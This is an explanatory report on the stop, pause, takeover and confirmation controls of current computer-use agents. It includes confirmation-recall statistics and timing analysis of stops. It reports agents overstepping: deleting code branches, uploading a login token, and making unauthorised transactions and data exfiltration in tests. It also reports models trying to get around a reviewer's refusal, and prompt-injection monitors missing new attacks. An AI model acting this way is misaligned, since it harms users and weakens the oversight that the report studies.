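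Microsoft documented the controls more clearly for an older preview, Copilot Web Actions, which ran in a cloud browser. In October 2025, Microsoft gave users separate buttons to pause, cancel or take control. Users could resume a paused task. If they took control, Copilot took no screenshots until they handed the browser back. Microsoft may have changed or withdrawn the preview since.

### Amazon Nova Act

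Developers use Nova Act to automate repeated work in a browser, so the person who intervenes is often a supervisor at a company rather than a consumer using an agent to shop. The August 2026 version of Amazon Web Services' *Amazon Nova Act* (2026) describes two kinds of intervention that developers can add. In a human approval, the workflow captures a screenshot and a reviewer approves, rejects or chooses from several options. In a takeover, a person operates the remote browser through a live video stream, for example to log in or solve a CAPTCHA.

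The reviewer can check the shoe size in the screenshot of the checkout page, whereas a ChatGPT Work user may have only ChatGPT's description.

Amazon Web Services also says elsewhere that Nova Act automatically escalates unresolved cases to people. According to the user guide, however, developers have to build the interventions into their workflows. Without a system to receive them, escalations may reach nobody. Amazon offers a ready-made system that developers can install in their own Amazon account, with a supervisor dashboard and alerts by email or Slack.

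Developers also choose how long a request waits for an answer. Amazon suggests that logins may need more time than CAPTCHAs. It tells developers to handle timeouts and rejections "gracefully", but not to treat a timeout as a refusal. If a workflow went ahead with an action after the approval request timed out, it would be acting without human approval.

The guide describes only one way to stop the agent, a command in the developer's code that also closes the browser Nova Act opened. It does not explain how a supervisor could take over before the workflow requests it, or how to hand the browser back.

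### Comparison of current products

The table below gives the date of each maker's documentation. "Not documented" means that the documentation discussed here does not describe the control. The control may still exist. For example, a chat window often has a stop button that a help page does not mention.

| Product and date | Pause | Stop | Takeover | Handback | Default approval mode | Continues unattended |
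|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude in Chrome, November 2026 | Not documented | Yes, but no button named | Not documented | Not documented | "Automatically approve" in the newer side panel | Scheduled tasks; otherwise not documented |
| Anthropic: Claude on the desktop, November 2026 | Not documented | At any point | Not documented | Not documented | Asks before using each app | Yes, while the computer is awake and the app is open |
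| Google: Gemini in Chrome, July 2026 | By taking over | "Stop", or close the tab | "Take over task" | "Resume" or "Give back task" | Approval of a plan, then of sensitive steps | While the user visits other sites |
| Google: Gemini computer-use tool, September 2026 | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Requests confirmation under its safety policies | Left to the developer |
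| Microsoft: Browse with Copilot, November 2026 | By interrupting | At any time | At any time | Start the task again | Asks for attention before certain actions | Not documented |
| Microsoft: Browse with Copilot at work, December 2026 | At any time | By interrupting | Not documented | Not documented | Confirmation of sensitive actions | Not documented |
| Amazon Web Services: Nova Act, August 2026 | While awaiting human approval | By a command in the code | If the developer adds it | Not documented | No human approval unless the developer adds it | Yes |
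| OpenAI: ChatGPT Work cloud browser, November 2026 | When ChatGPT needs the user | Not documented | Through a link | Not documented | Asks before new websites and consequential actions | Yes, even with the user's computer off |

Google gives the clearest instructions for handing control back. Without such instructions, a user who has changed something during a takeover may not know whether the agent will notice the change or has already resumed. The risk is greater in a shared browser, where the user and the agent can click on the same page.

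### The AI Agent Index

The AI Agent Index, hosted at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is an outside audit of what makers disclose about their agents. Every entry has the same headings, including user approval, monitoring and emergency stops. Many statements link to the makers' pages and to archived copies, and the entries mark information that the reviewers could not find or found unclear.

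The AI Agent Index records that users of Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, can pause or stop the agent at any time and can follow its actions and written reasoning. The reviewers found it unclear whether there were other ways to monitor the agent.

The entry for OpenAI's ChatGPT agent contains the same statement about pausing and stopping. It also places the agent at autonomy level 2 when it and the user can pass control back and forth, level 3 when it asks for feedback, and level 4 when it continues without receiving any. A user can therefore have the same stop button whether they are working alongside the agent or have not answered its question.

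The Index records whether a maker documents a control but does not test whether it works. ChatGPT agent ran in a remote browser, while Comet runs on the user's own machine, so a stop had to reach each agent by a different route. The two entries still describe the stop in identical words, and neither indicates how quickly the agent halts or whether a click already sent still takes effect.

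## The companies' own tests of confirmations and automatic pauses

In OpenAI's own tests, published in 2026, its agents asked for confirmation in 98 to 100% of cases involving payments and in 91 to 94% of cases in a broader category of consequential actions. Anthropic has published error rates for an automatic check that approves actions in the user's place. The check rarely blocks harmless work, but it let through 17% of a small set of actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

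### Operator's mistakes and the first recall figure

Before releasing Operator in January 2025, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the model made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

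- an email to the wrong recipient
- two cases of labels wrongly removed from emails in bulk
- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date
- a wrong item in a food delivery order.

OpenAI says that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90% but does not explain how it calculated this. The figure is close to Operator's average confirmation recall (how often the agent asks for confirmation when it should), which was 92% on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. If OpenAI assumed that users catch every mistake they are asked about, 92% recall would give roughly the reduction it reports. But users can miss mistakes even when asked, for example by checking the name of the drug in a medication reminder and overlooking the date.

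Recall also does not count unnecessary questions, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100%. OpenAI did not report how often Operator asked unnecessarily.

### An errand with ten consequential actions

A recall of 92% sounds high, but the chance of a missed confirmation grows with the length of the task. Suppose a user has moved house and asks the agent to send the new address to ten companies. Each message needs a confirmation. If the agent asks with a probability of 0.92 each time, independently of the other times, the probability that it asks all ten times is 0.92^10, or about 0.43. The probability that it sends at least one message without asking is therefore:

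1 − 0.92^10 ≈ 0.57, or 57%

On average, the agent would send 0.8 of the ten messages without asking for confirmation. Most of these would probably be correct, and a missed confirmation only does harm if the action is wrong.

Missed confirmations are unlikely to be independent across the ten messages, however. The messages resemble each other, so a model that treats one as routine may treat the others the same way. It might also take the user's approval of the first message as permission for the rest. In the extreme case, the agent asks about either all ten messages or none. The chance of any missed confirmation is then only 8%, but when the agent misses one, it sends all ten messages without asking.

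Recall for a particular errand may also differ from the average. If it were only 80% for the kind of action involved, the chance of at least one missed confirmation would be 89%, again assuming that misses are independent. OpenAI did not publish Operator's recall for each of the 20 categories, so users could not tell which errands needed closer watching.

### Confirmation recall since Operator

In May 2025, OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model, o3. On the same confirmation test, OpenAI (2025) reported a recall of 94% overall and 100% for financial transactions.

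ChatGPT agent's recall was 91.0% that July. OpenAI called this an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were false negatives, which presumably means that the test marked correct behaviour as a failure. Recall was higher for three kinds of critical action: 100.0% for completing financial transactions and for editing permissions (for example, on shared documents), and 99.9% for sending high-stakes communications. OpenAI also manually tested the agent on eight tasks in which it might mistakenly share sensitive data, and it passed all eight.

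OpenAI retested both versions of Operator for comparison. The original scored 90.8% and the o3 version 92.1%, both slightly lower than before. A difference of one or two points between system cards is therefore weak evidence that one agent asks for confirmation more reliably than another.

For its 2026 models, OpenAI reports separate scores for financial transactions, high-stakes communication and "general confirmation". The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) does not define these scores, but they probably also measure recall. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.94 for general confirmation. The July system card for GPT-5.6 again covers confirmations. Tabbit, an outside website, gives the scores for Terra, one of the three GPT-5.6 models.

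| Model and publication date of the score | General or overall | Financial transactions | High-stakes communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 92% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Operator with o3, May 2025 | 94% | 100% | Not reported |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 91.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, April 2026 | 91% | 99% | 99% |
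| GPT-5.4 Thinking, April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, July 2026 | 94% | 98% | 98% |

The general confirmation score has hardly changed since 2025. At 94%, an agent taking ten independent actions that each require confirmation still has about a 46% chance of missing at least one. The shoe buyer can be more confident that the agent will ask before paying.

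These scores apply to OpenAI's own confirmation policy, its instructions for when the model should ask the user to confirm an action. OpenAI can change the policy quickly if it finds a problem, and developers who use the model in their own products can customise it. If a developer relaxes the policy, their agent may ask less often than the scores suggest.

Confirmation recall measures whether the agent asks for confirmation, not whether the user reads the request and answers well. If the agent asks to buy shoes in size 24 instead of 42 and the user approves, the confirmation still counts as a success.

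### Unintended actions by GPT-6 Astra

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published a test that measures how often the agent does something the user did not want. Its tasks use realistic workplace applications, such as email, web browsing and sales software. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but each had a safe solution. A comparable task for the shoe buyer's agent might be to reorder "the grey pair" from an account that lists two grey pairs.

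OpenAI ran each model with and without the confirmation policy, which users get by default. The table shows the share of unintended outcomes reported in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026).

| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra without policy | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
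| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate. Astra's fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, which might be chance, as OpenAI gives neither the number of tasks nor a margin of error. OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, so the written policy may have had less to prevent. The policy still seems useful for payments, where it lowered Astra's rate by about a third. It did not reduce data exfiltration (sending private data where it should not go).

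Even with the policy, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of cases. The rate for GPT-5.6 Terra was 4.6%, although Tabbit gives it a confirmation score of 0.98 for financial transactions. Both results can be right because the tests differ. A model may reliably ask for confirmation at an obvious payment page and still misjudge what the user has authorised in an ambiguous task. OpenAI chose difficult tasks, so the rates do not show how often unauthorised transactions happen in ordinary use.

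OpenAI also had people attack its always-on dots before launching them. The first tests revealed weaknesses in how dots disclosed sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy and reports that this solved the problems in the scenarios it retested. In some of those scenarios, the user had told the dot never to ask for permission.

### The monitor for prompt injection

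A prompt injection might keep the agent from asking for confirmation with a false claim that the user has already approved the order. Operator's separate screen monitor could still pause the task.

OpenAI tested the monitor on 77 injection attempts that people had created while trying to break Operator. The monitor caught 99% of them, missing one borderline case that did not fool Operator. During one of these testing sessions, new attacks had reduced the monitor's recall to 79%, and OpenAI raised it back to 99% within a day. A new kind of attack could therefore get past the monitor until someone noticed.

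The monitor also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens from Operator's normal work, or about 0.34%. In a task with 30 screens, if each screen had this chance of a false alarm independently of the others, the probability of at least one needless pause would be:

1 − (1 − 46/13,704)^30 ≈ 0.10, or 10%

False alarms would thus interrupt about one in ten of the shoe buyer's harmless errands. They probably cluster, however, because the same suspicious-looking advertisement can appear on several pages of a shop. If so, they would interrupt fewer than one errand in ten, but would interrupt some errands repeatedly.

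OpenAI reports 90% precision for the monitor, meaning nine out of ten alarms in the test were real. Attacks were common in that test, but they are presumably rare on the pages most people visit. If one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, the monitor would raise about 34 false alarms for every real one. A user who had safely resumed the task after many false alarms might also resume it after a real one.

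The monitor supplemented the model's own resistance to injected instructions. In 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions, Operator's model followed the injected instruction 62% of the time without safeguards and 23% of the time after OpenAI's training and other measures. With o3, the rate fell to 20%, and OpenAI left the monitor unchanged. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI mentioned several automated monitors but did not publish their error rates.

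The newest results show that models have become much harder to manipulate. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, tried 1,810 attacks on GPT-6 Astra in coding, computer-use and other tool-use tasks. With up to 15 attempts per scenario, it estimated an attack success rate of 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results measure resistance to attack, so they don't supply the missing false-alarm rate for current monitors.

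In a separate test, OpenAI sent dots 500 simulated emails in each of 100 runs. About a third of the emails were attacks, and none of the attacks succeeded. In the records that OpenAI inspected, the dots often withheld the risky action themselves, without a separate monitor having to stop them, and notified or asked the user.

### Automatic approval

In auto mode, the automatic approval setting in Claude Code, a model called a classifier sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Anthropic has published the classifier's error rates, but they might not apply to "Automatically approve" in Claude in Chrome, because judging a command in a programming project differs from judging a click on a web page.

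Anthropic developed auto mode partly because Claude sometimes took more initiative than the user wanted. Its internal incident log includes cases in which a model deleted remote branches of a code project after misunderstanding an instruction, or uploaded an engineer's login token to a company computing cluster.

Anthropic tested the two-stage classifier on ordinary actions, on real actions in which Claude had been overeager, and on artificial attempts to send data out. The website gu-log (2026) reported the results below, which are from March 2026.

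| Test set | What counts as an error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from real use | Blocking a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Allowing the action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Allowing the action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage evidently clears many actions that the first one flags. This removes most of the needless blocks but lets more bad actions through. Anthropic thus accepted more misses to avoid interrupting the user. The 17% is only about nine actions, so the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%.

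If 0.4% of actions are needlessly blocked, the chance of at least one such block in 100 independent actions is about a third. As in Claude in Chrome, a single block does not necessarily interrupt the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session.

The classifier may do much worse when it is unclear what the user has authorised. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside experiment with deliberately ambiguous tasks, in which auto mode allowed 81.0% of the unauthorised actions and blocked 19.8% of the authorised ones.

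OpenAI found a similar, though apparently smaller, weakness in Auto-review, the corresponding check in Codex, which uses a second model to review certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. To test it for dots, OpenAI edited records of its employees' dots so that an action was no longer allowed, for example by removing the user's sentence permitting it. It created 30 cases for each of six kinds of risk, including payments and unauthorised messages. OpenAI reports that the reviewer generally did well but was slightly weaker when the user's authorisation was ambiguous.

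For a block to help, the agent must also accept the decision. In another test, OpenAI started each run just after Auto-review had refused an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly with a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

#### The classifier compared with people

Before making auto mode the default on most of its subscription plans, Anthropic also ran a controlled study of how well 1,053 paid testers responded to permission requests. OpenAI's recall figures don't measure this. Hyrax, an outside website, reports that the testers blocked a dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

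The testers also became less careful. According to Hyrax, they blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after answering 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Asking more often can therefore raise an agent's confirmation recall but make users' answers less reliable.

Anthropic concludes that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The difference is large, but it concerns dangerous commands in a programming tool, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its product works. Paid testers may also have had less to lose than people working on their own files. A command can be hard to understand even for someone who reads it, whereas someone buying shoes only has to check the size, price and address on one order and is spending their own money.

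## What a stop does to an action already under way

A stop can prevent the agent's next action, but it cannot take back a click that has already reached an online shop's page. Once the shop's server has accepted an order, the buyer has to cancel it with the shop. Before then, how much a stop prevents depends on how fast the user reacts and where in the harness the developer put the check for a stop.

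Suppose the shoe buyer's agent has chosen size 24 instead of 42 and is going to click "Place order" without asking for confirmation. The buyer might press stop at any of six moments.

### While the model is still generating

If the stop comes while the model is working out its next action from the latest screenshot, none of its new response has reached the shop, so the harness only has to cancel the request or ignore the answer. Earlier steps may already have put the wrong shoes in the basket, where the buyer can remove them by hand. If the agent also typed in the delivery address, the shop may have it, and the buyer would have to ask the shop to delete it.

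If a model's response is cut off, it may contain only part of an action, such as a typing command with half an address. As of November 2026, OpenAI tells developers not to execute a partially generated action.

A stop pressed at a random time would probably arrive while the agent is planning or reflecting. In a June 2025 test by Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, these activities took up about 75 to 94% of one agent's time, according to AI Engineer's *Computer Use* (2026), an explainer from a series of developer conferences. Newer agents may divide their time differently, especially if they issue long batches of actions.

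The harness also has to check for a stop before it runs the actions in the model's response. Anthropic's sample program from November 2026 never checks whether the user has pressed stop. If a developer added a check only at the start of each step, and a buyer pressed stop while the model was generating, the next batch of actions would still run to its end.

### When an action is waiting to run

If a stop arrives after the model has finished its request to click "Place order" but before the harness has passed the click to the browser, the harness can drop the click, and the shop receives nothing. The buyer has nothing to undo except the results of earlier steps.

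The stop leaves an unanswered request in the conversation record, which matters if the buyer wants the task to continue. Anthropic requires a result for every action Claude requests and rejects the harness's next message if any result is missing. When an action fails, the harness must report the later actions in the batch as not executed, using fixed wording that gives the failure as the reason.

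Anthropic's guide has no equivalent wording for a stop by the user. If a developer reused the fixed wording, Claude would receive a message that an action had failed and might try another way to place the order the buyer had just stopped. Under OpenAI's more general rule for refused confirmations, the harness must report what did and did not run before prompting the model to continue.

### In the middle of a batch

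If a stop arrives after the harness has run three of six actions, it does not undo those three. It can prevent the remaining three only if the harness checks for a stop between actions.

The harness developer decides whether a stop interrupts a batch of actions, because their application runs the batch. Anthropic's rules for batches cover failed actions and human approval but not a stop by the user. OpenAI tells developers to "support cancellation" but does not specify where in a batch to check for it.

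The difference can decide whether the shoes arrive. Suppose the buyer's address and card are saved in the shop account, and the model returns six actions that take half a second each:

1. Open the size menu.
2. Choose size 24.
3. Click "Add to basket".
4. Open the checkout.
5. Accept the terms.
6. Click "Place order".

The wrong size appears on screen after one second. The table compares a harness that checks for a stop after every action with one that checks only after the whole batch.

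| Stop reaches the harness after | Action then running | Check after every action | Check only after the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 seconds | 3, adding to the basket | Halts at 1.5 seconds; three actions never run | Halts at 3.0 seconds; order placed |
| 1.8 seconds | 4, opening the checkout | Halts at 2.0 seconds; two actions never run | Halts at 3.0 seconds; order placed |
| 2.8 seconds | 6, clicking "Place order" | Halts at 3.0 seconds; order placed | Halts at 3.0 seconds; order placed |

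The buyer has 1.5 seconds to press stop after the wrong size appears if the agent checks for a stop after every action. If it checks only after the batch, a stop pressed during the batch cannot prevent the order, so the buyer would have had to press the button before the mistake existed.

These figures assume that the buyer can see the browser live. Claude typically requests a screenshot only at the end of a batch. A buyer who saw only those screenshots would see the wrong size after three seconds, together with the order confirmation, so checking between actions would not help.

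A developer can also switch off batches with an Anthropic setting that limits Claude to at most one action per response. If each response takes two seconds, sending six actions one at a time takes ten seconds longer than sending them together, but the user has time to see each action before the next.

#### Long actions and scripts

Even if the harness checks for a stop after every action, it may respond too late, because a single action can last a long time. Claude can ask the harness to wait or hold down a key for up to 300 seconds, or to press a key up to 100 times. If that key is Delete, the harness has to be able to interrupt the action partway through to prevent further deletions.

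When actions are sent as a script, the harness may receive only one call, even though the script contains all six actions. OpenAI's sample program asks for approval before it runs each script, but that approval covers everything in the script. Like a confirmation check, a stop check has to be in the functions that the script calls.

A stop can also leave a mouse button or key held down. Claude can press and release the mouse button as two separate actions. If the harness stops between them, the button stays down, and the user's next movement might drag something across the screen. OpenAI's Ruby sample avoids this for drags by releasing the button even if the movement fails. A harness would need to do similar clean-up after a stop.

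OpenClaw is an agent that can operate browsers and desktops. Its August 2026 release notes, *v2026.8.1*, list a fix to stop typing on a Mac when control is cancelled and another to cancel local browser actions when the agent's turn is stopped. The wording suggests that in earlier versions the agent could keep typing or clicking after a stop.

### After the click has reached the page

Suppose an agent is stopped just after it clicks "Place order", while the page is preparing or sending the request to the shop's server. The harness can prevent further clicks, but it cannot withdraw this one.

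Closing the tab might prevent the order if the browser has not yet sent the request. If the browser has already sent it, closing the tab only hides the result. The order may or may not exist, which AI Engineer calls an unknown outcome, and the buyer has to check the shop's order history or wait for an email.

A stop can sometimes still prevent the action after the click, because the page may reject the order over an empty field or ask "Are you sure?" before it sends anything. In Zendesk, a customer-support program, clicking "Submit" in draft mode opens a warning, and the reply goes out only after a click on "Send". With draft mode off, the warning does not appear. Changing a setting can therefore move the commit point from one click to another, and a harness that checks only for the label "Submit" cannot distinguish the two cases.

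### After the shop has accepted the order

Stopping an agent after it has placed an order can prevent only later actions, such as signing up for the shop's newsletter or trying to order again. The order remains, and the buyer's card has probably been charged.

The server can accept an order before the confirmation page appears, so a buyer who presses stop while the page is still loading may wrongly believe they stopped the order.

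Going back in the browser changes only what the browser displays, and restoring an earlier copy of a virtual desktop does not change the shop's records. The buyer still has to cancel the order or return the shoes. AI Engineer calls such a step compensation, because it counters the first action with a new one, and warns that it can fail or lead to a different final state. For example, a shop might refund the shoes but keep the delivery charge. Compensation is itself a consequential action, so a stopped agent should not cancel the order unless the buyer has asked it to.

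### While a download or script is still running

An agent may have started work that continues without it, such as the invoice download or a script that compares prices. Ending the agent's loop does not necessarily end that work. AI Engineer distinguishes between accepting a stop request and quiescence, when nothing the stop was meant to cover is still active. It cites the documentation of Temporal, a system for running long tasks, according to which work may continue after a timeout or cancellation.

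OpenClaw is unusually precise about what happens when a download is cancelled. The download stops and does not publish unwanted partial files, but one already in its final save can still finish. A user who cancelled an invoice download might then still find the file in a folder and have to delete it by hand.

The agent's environment may also stay open. In OpenAI's practice setup, the virtual desktop keeps running after the controlling program exits, until the developer removes it with a separate command. For rented browsers, OpenAI advises developers to set a session timeout and release the session even if the run fails. Otherwise, a browser might stay signed in to the buyer's shop account after the agent has stopped.

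### The Esc key in Claude Code

Claude Code holds a machine-wide lock while it operates a Mac, so two sessions cannot use the same screen and pointer. If a second session tries, it receives a message naming the session that holds the lock.

According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's page, pressing Esc aborts the current action, releases the lock, brings back the apps that Claude had hidden and returns control to the user. Pressing Ctrl+C in the terminal also returns control in this way. Once the lock is released, another Claude Code session could presumably start using the computer, so someone running several sessions may have to stop more than one.

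The shoe order could not happen in this mode, because as of June 2026 Claude Code could view browsers but not click in them. In a comparable case with a mail program, the message stays unsent if the user presses Esc before Claude clicks "Send". Anthropic does not say what happens if the click has already reached the mail program. It also does not mention the remaining actions in a batch, although Claude Code presumably discards them when it returns control.

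Users can stop a Codex desktop task at any time, but OpenAI's May 2026 guide to desktop use in Codex does not cover actions already under way, partly completed batches, work that continues in the background or how to resume safely after a stop.

### The PyAutoGUI fail-safe

The Python scripts in OpenAI's developer guide use PyAutoGUI, a library that moves the pointer and presses keys. OpenAI tells developers to keep the library's fail-safe enabled.

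The user triggers PyAutoGUI's fail-safe by pushing the pointer into any of the four corners of the main screen. The next time the script calls a PyAutoGUI function, the library detects the pointer there and raises an error, which ends the script unless the script handles it. The user therefore doesn't have to click a small stop button while the program is also moving the pointer. PyAutoGUI waits a tenth of a second after each call to give the user time to reach a corner.

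With a tenth of a second between calls, a script can make about ten calls per second if the actions themselves take almost no time. A user who needs one second to notice a mistake and push the pointer into a corner may be ten actions too late.

The fail-safe also works only when the script calls PyAutoGUI. Other instructions do not have the pause, according to the programming book Automate the Boring Stuff. While the script waits for a download or runs a long calculation, moving the pointer has no effect until the next PyAutoGUI call. Scripts that control a browser through Playwright, the library in OpenAI's JavaScript examples, do not have this fail-safe.

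The user must also be able to move the pointer the script is using. OpenAI recommends running generated code in an isolated environment, where the user's own mouse has no effect unless a viewer forwards its movements.

Finally, the model could switch the fail-safe off with one line of Python. In OpenAI's sample, the scripting tool's description includes an instruction to keep the fail-safe enabled, but the model might not follow it. A developer who wants to rely on the fail-safe would have to reject scripts that disable it or catch the error it raises. Ending the script from outside would be more reliable.

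### How quickly the user has to react

The order of events implies a timing condition. It is an analysis of the sequence described above, not a rule published by a maker. If the user reacts to an action on the screen, a stop succeeds only if:

reaction time + transmission delay < time from the action becoming visible to its commit point

The transmission delay is the time between the button press and the harness acting on it, including any wait for the next check in a batch.

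Suppose the pointer moves onto "Place order", the agent clicks 0.3 seconds later, and the server accepts the order 0.4 seconds after that. A stop must arrive within those 0.7 seconds to prevent the order. If the buyer needs 0.8 seconds to react and the stop takes another 0.2 seconds to arrive, it is 0.3 seconds too late. A stop that only halts the harness must arrive even sooner, before the click.

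The buyer has much longer to react if the mistake is visible in advance. If the wrong size appears on the basket page four steps before the order, and each step takes five seconds, the buyer has about 20 seconds to notice it, which is enough for someone who is watching. A stop button is therefore most useful against mistakes that develop over several steps, and least useful when one unexpected click does the damage, as with an email link that cancels an order as soon as it opens.

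Some users have no time to stop a wrong action before it takes effect. If an agent reports progress only after each batch of actions, the user may first learn of a wrong order from the message that the agent has placed it. A faster stop button would not help in that case.

#### How a confirmation changes the timing

A confirmation delays an action before it runs. The harness receives the click on "Place order" but does not run it until the buyer approves it, as Google requires for actions that its safety system marks for confirmation. The buyer does not have to react quickly and can take an hour to notice that the size is wrong.

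A five-second countdown before each purchase would also lengthen the interval, but unlike a confirmation, it would help only someone who was watching.

The page can change while a request for approval is pending. The price might rise from 95 to 105 euros, or a banner might push the button down so that the approved click lands on something else. OpenAI's sample program rechecks the button's position immediately before clicking and cancels the click if the button has moved. For a purchase, the harness would also have to compare the price, size and address with what the buyer approved. AI Engineer recommends treating an approval as invalid if such details change.

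### Resuming after a stop

Users often stop an agent intending to have it continue. A buyer might correct the size, for example, and then want the agent to finish the order. The agent then continues from a page that may have changed since its last screenshot.

#### A half-filled form

If the stop came while the agent was typing the delivery address, the field may contain "12 Station Ro". If the agent then types the whole address again, the result may be "12 Station Ro12 Station Road", because typed text goes in at the cursor unless something is selected. Some browser tools avoid this by setting the field's whole value at once. With other tools, the agent has to clear the field first.

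A form that looks finished can also mislead the agent. If the agent stops after filling in a discount code, it may later assume that the shop has applied the discount, although nobody has clicked "Apply". Text in a field doesn't show whether the shop has saved it.

#### A duplicate order

The most harmful mistake on resuming is probably repeating an action that already worked. Suppose the buyer presses stop just after the agent has clicked "Place order", and the harness halts before taking another screenshot. The record then contains a request to click but no result. If the page still shows the button when the buyer resumes the task, the model may well click it again and order a second pair.

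The harness can make this more likely by reporting the click as not executed. It has to distinguish an action it never sent from one it sent without learning the outcome. Anthropic lets developers describe an error in their own words, so a harness could tell Claude that the click reached the page and that it must check for an order before trying again.

AI Engineer recommends settling the question with the receiving system's records, in this case the shop's order history. The agent or the buyer may find that:

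- the order exists, in which case the agent must not place it again
- the order is still being processed, in which case the agent has to wait
- the shop has no order and no request that could still become one, in which case a new attempt is safe if the buyer still wants the shoes
- the outcome remains unclear, in which case someone should investigate before the agent tries again.

An empty order history alone does not show that the stop prevented the purchase, because the first request may still be on its way. A buyer who checks after two seconds, finds nothing and tells the agent to try again could end up with two orders.

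Some servers recognise a repeated request and process it only once, a property called idempotency. The site has to provide this. An online shop, for example, can give each checkout its own number and accept that number only once. The agent cannot tell from an ordinary button whether the shop does this, so AI Engineer advises against assuming that a second click is safe unless the application documents that it is.

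To make these checks possible, the harness needs to save the account, the item, the values entered, the time of the click and any order number that appeared, not just the word "submitted". The buyer can then search for that particular order.

#### A stale screenshot

The model chooses a click's coordinates from the last screenshot it received. If the user scrolls, closes a banner or opens another page during a pause, those coordinates may no longer match the screen. For example, if the "Continue" button moves down 80 pixels, a click at its old position may land on an advertisement or on "Remove item".

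Keystrokes have the same problem. Suppose the agent is paused just before it presses the space bar to activate a button, and a dialog opens during the pause. If the dialog moves keyboard focus to its "Cancel" button, the space bar will activate "Cancel" when the agent resumes.

The harness can avoid both mistakes by discarding any actions left over from before the pause and sending the model a new screenshot. OpenAI tells developers to provide a current screenshot whenever the state of the interface is unknown. As of August 2026, OpenClaw stops with an error if an action refers to an out-of-date page or screen. It also pauses a batch after the browser moves to a new page, so the agent can plan its next action from the current content.

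When the buyer takes control, any keystrokes the agent has already queued may arrive in the field where the buyer is typing a card number. According to AI Engineer, a takeover button alone does not guarantee that the agent's earlier input has finished, so developers have to verify this for the system they use. The buyer can reduce the risk by waiting until the page has stopped changing before typing.

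## Experiments that interrupt agents or change the screen mid-task

In one 2026 experiment, researchers corrected requests partway through web tasks, and the best of six models completed the corrected task a little more than half the time. In another, a small model watched the screen while the agent was reasoning, and the harness dropped clicks whose target had moved. Both experiments used research agents and scripted events, so they don't measure how quickly or reliably the stop button works in ChatGPT, Claude or any other shipped product.

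### Correcting a request partway through

Zou and colleagues built their benchmark, InterruptBench, from 165 existing tasks on test websites: a forum, a code-hosting service, a shop's administration pages, a map and an online shop. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a faulty version of the request and a later message from the user that put it right. The researchers checked by hand that the agent needed the message to solve the task. They used three types of interruption, which for the shoe buyer might look like this:

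- Addition: the buyer asks for grey running shoes and later adds that the size is 42.
- Revision: the buyer asks for size 24 and later corrects it to 42.
- Retraction: the buyer also asks for reflective strips and later drops that requirement.

To decide when to interrupt the agent, the researchers first let it carry out the faulty request to the end and counted its actions. They then replayed the run, inserted the message 60% of the way through and let the agent continue. In a run of ten actions, the message would arrive after the sixth, and the website would keep any changes those six actions had made. The message always arrives between actions, so the benchmark does not test interruptions during an action.

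A run succeeds if the result matches the corrected request. The table shows each model's success rate after the message and, in brackets, its rate when given only the faulty request. The percentages are calculated from the paper's case counts, using the main text's definitions of the labels.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
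| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

All six models made some use of the corrections, but the table does not show how much harm an interruption does, because the study has no runs in which agents got the complete request from the start. Some of Opus's failures may be on tasks it could not have done even without an interruption. The Claude models date from 2025 and newer ones have since been released, so current agents may do better.

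In a second experiment, the researchers split the missing information into up to three messages of mixed types. With all three, Opus completed 42% of the tasks, compared with 52 to 55% when a single message contained the whole correction. The agent ends up with the same information in both cases, so corrections may be harder to use when they arrive in pieces, although the requests and the timing also differed.

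The success rate rose for about ten actions after the message and then levelled off. A user whose agent is still on the wrong track by then may do better to stop it than to keep waiting.

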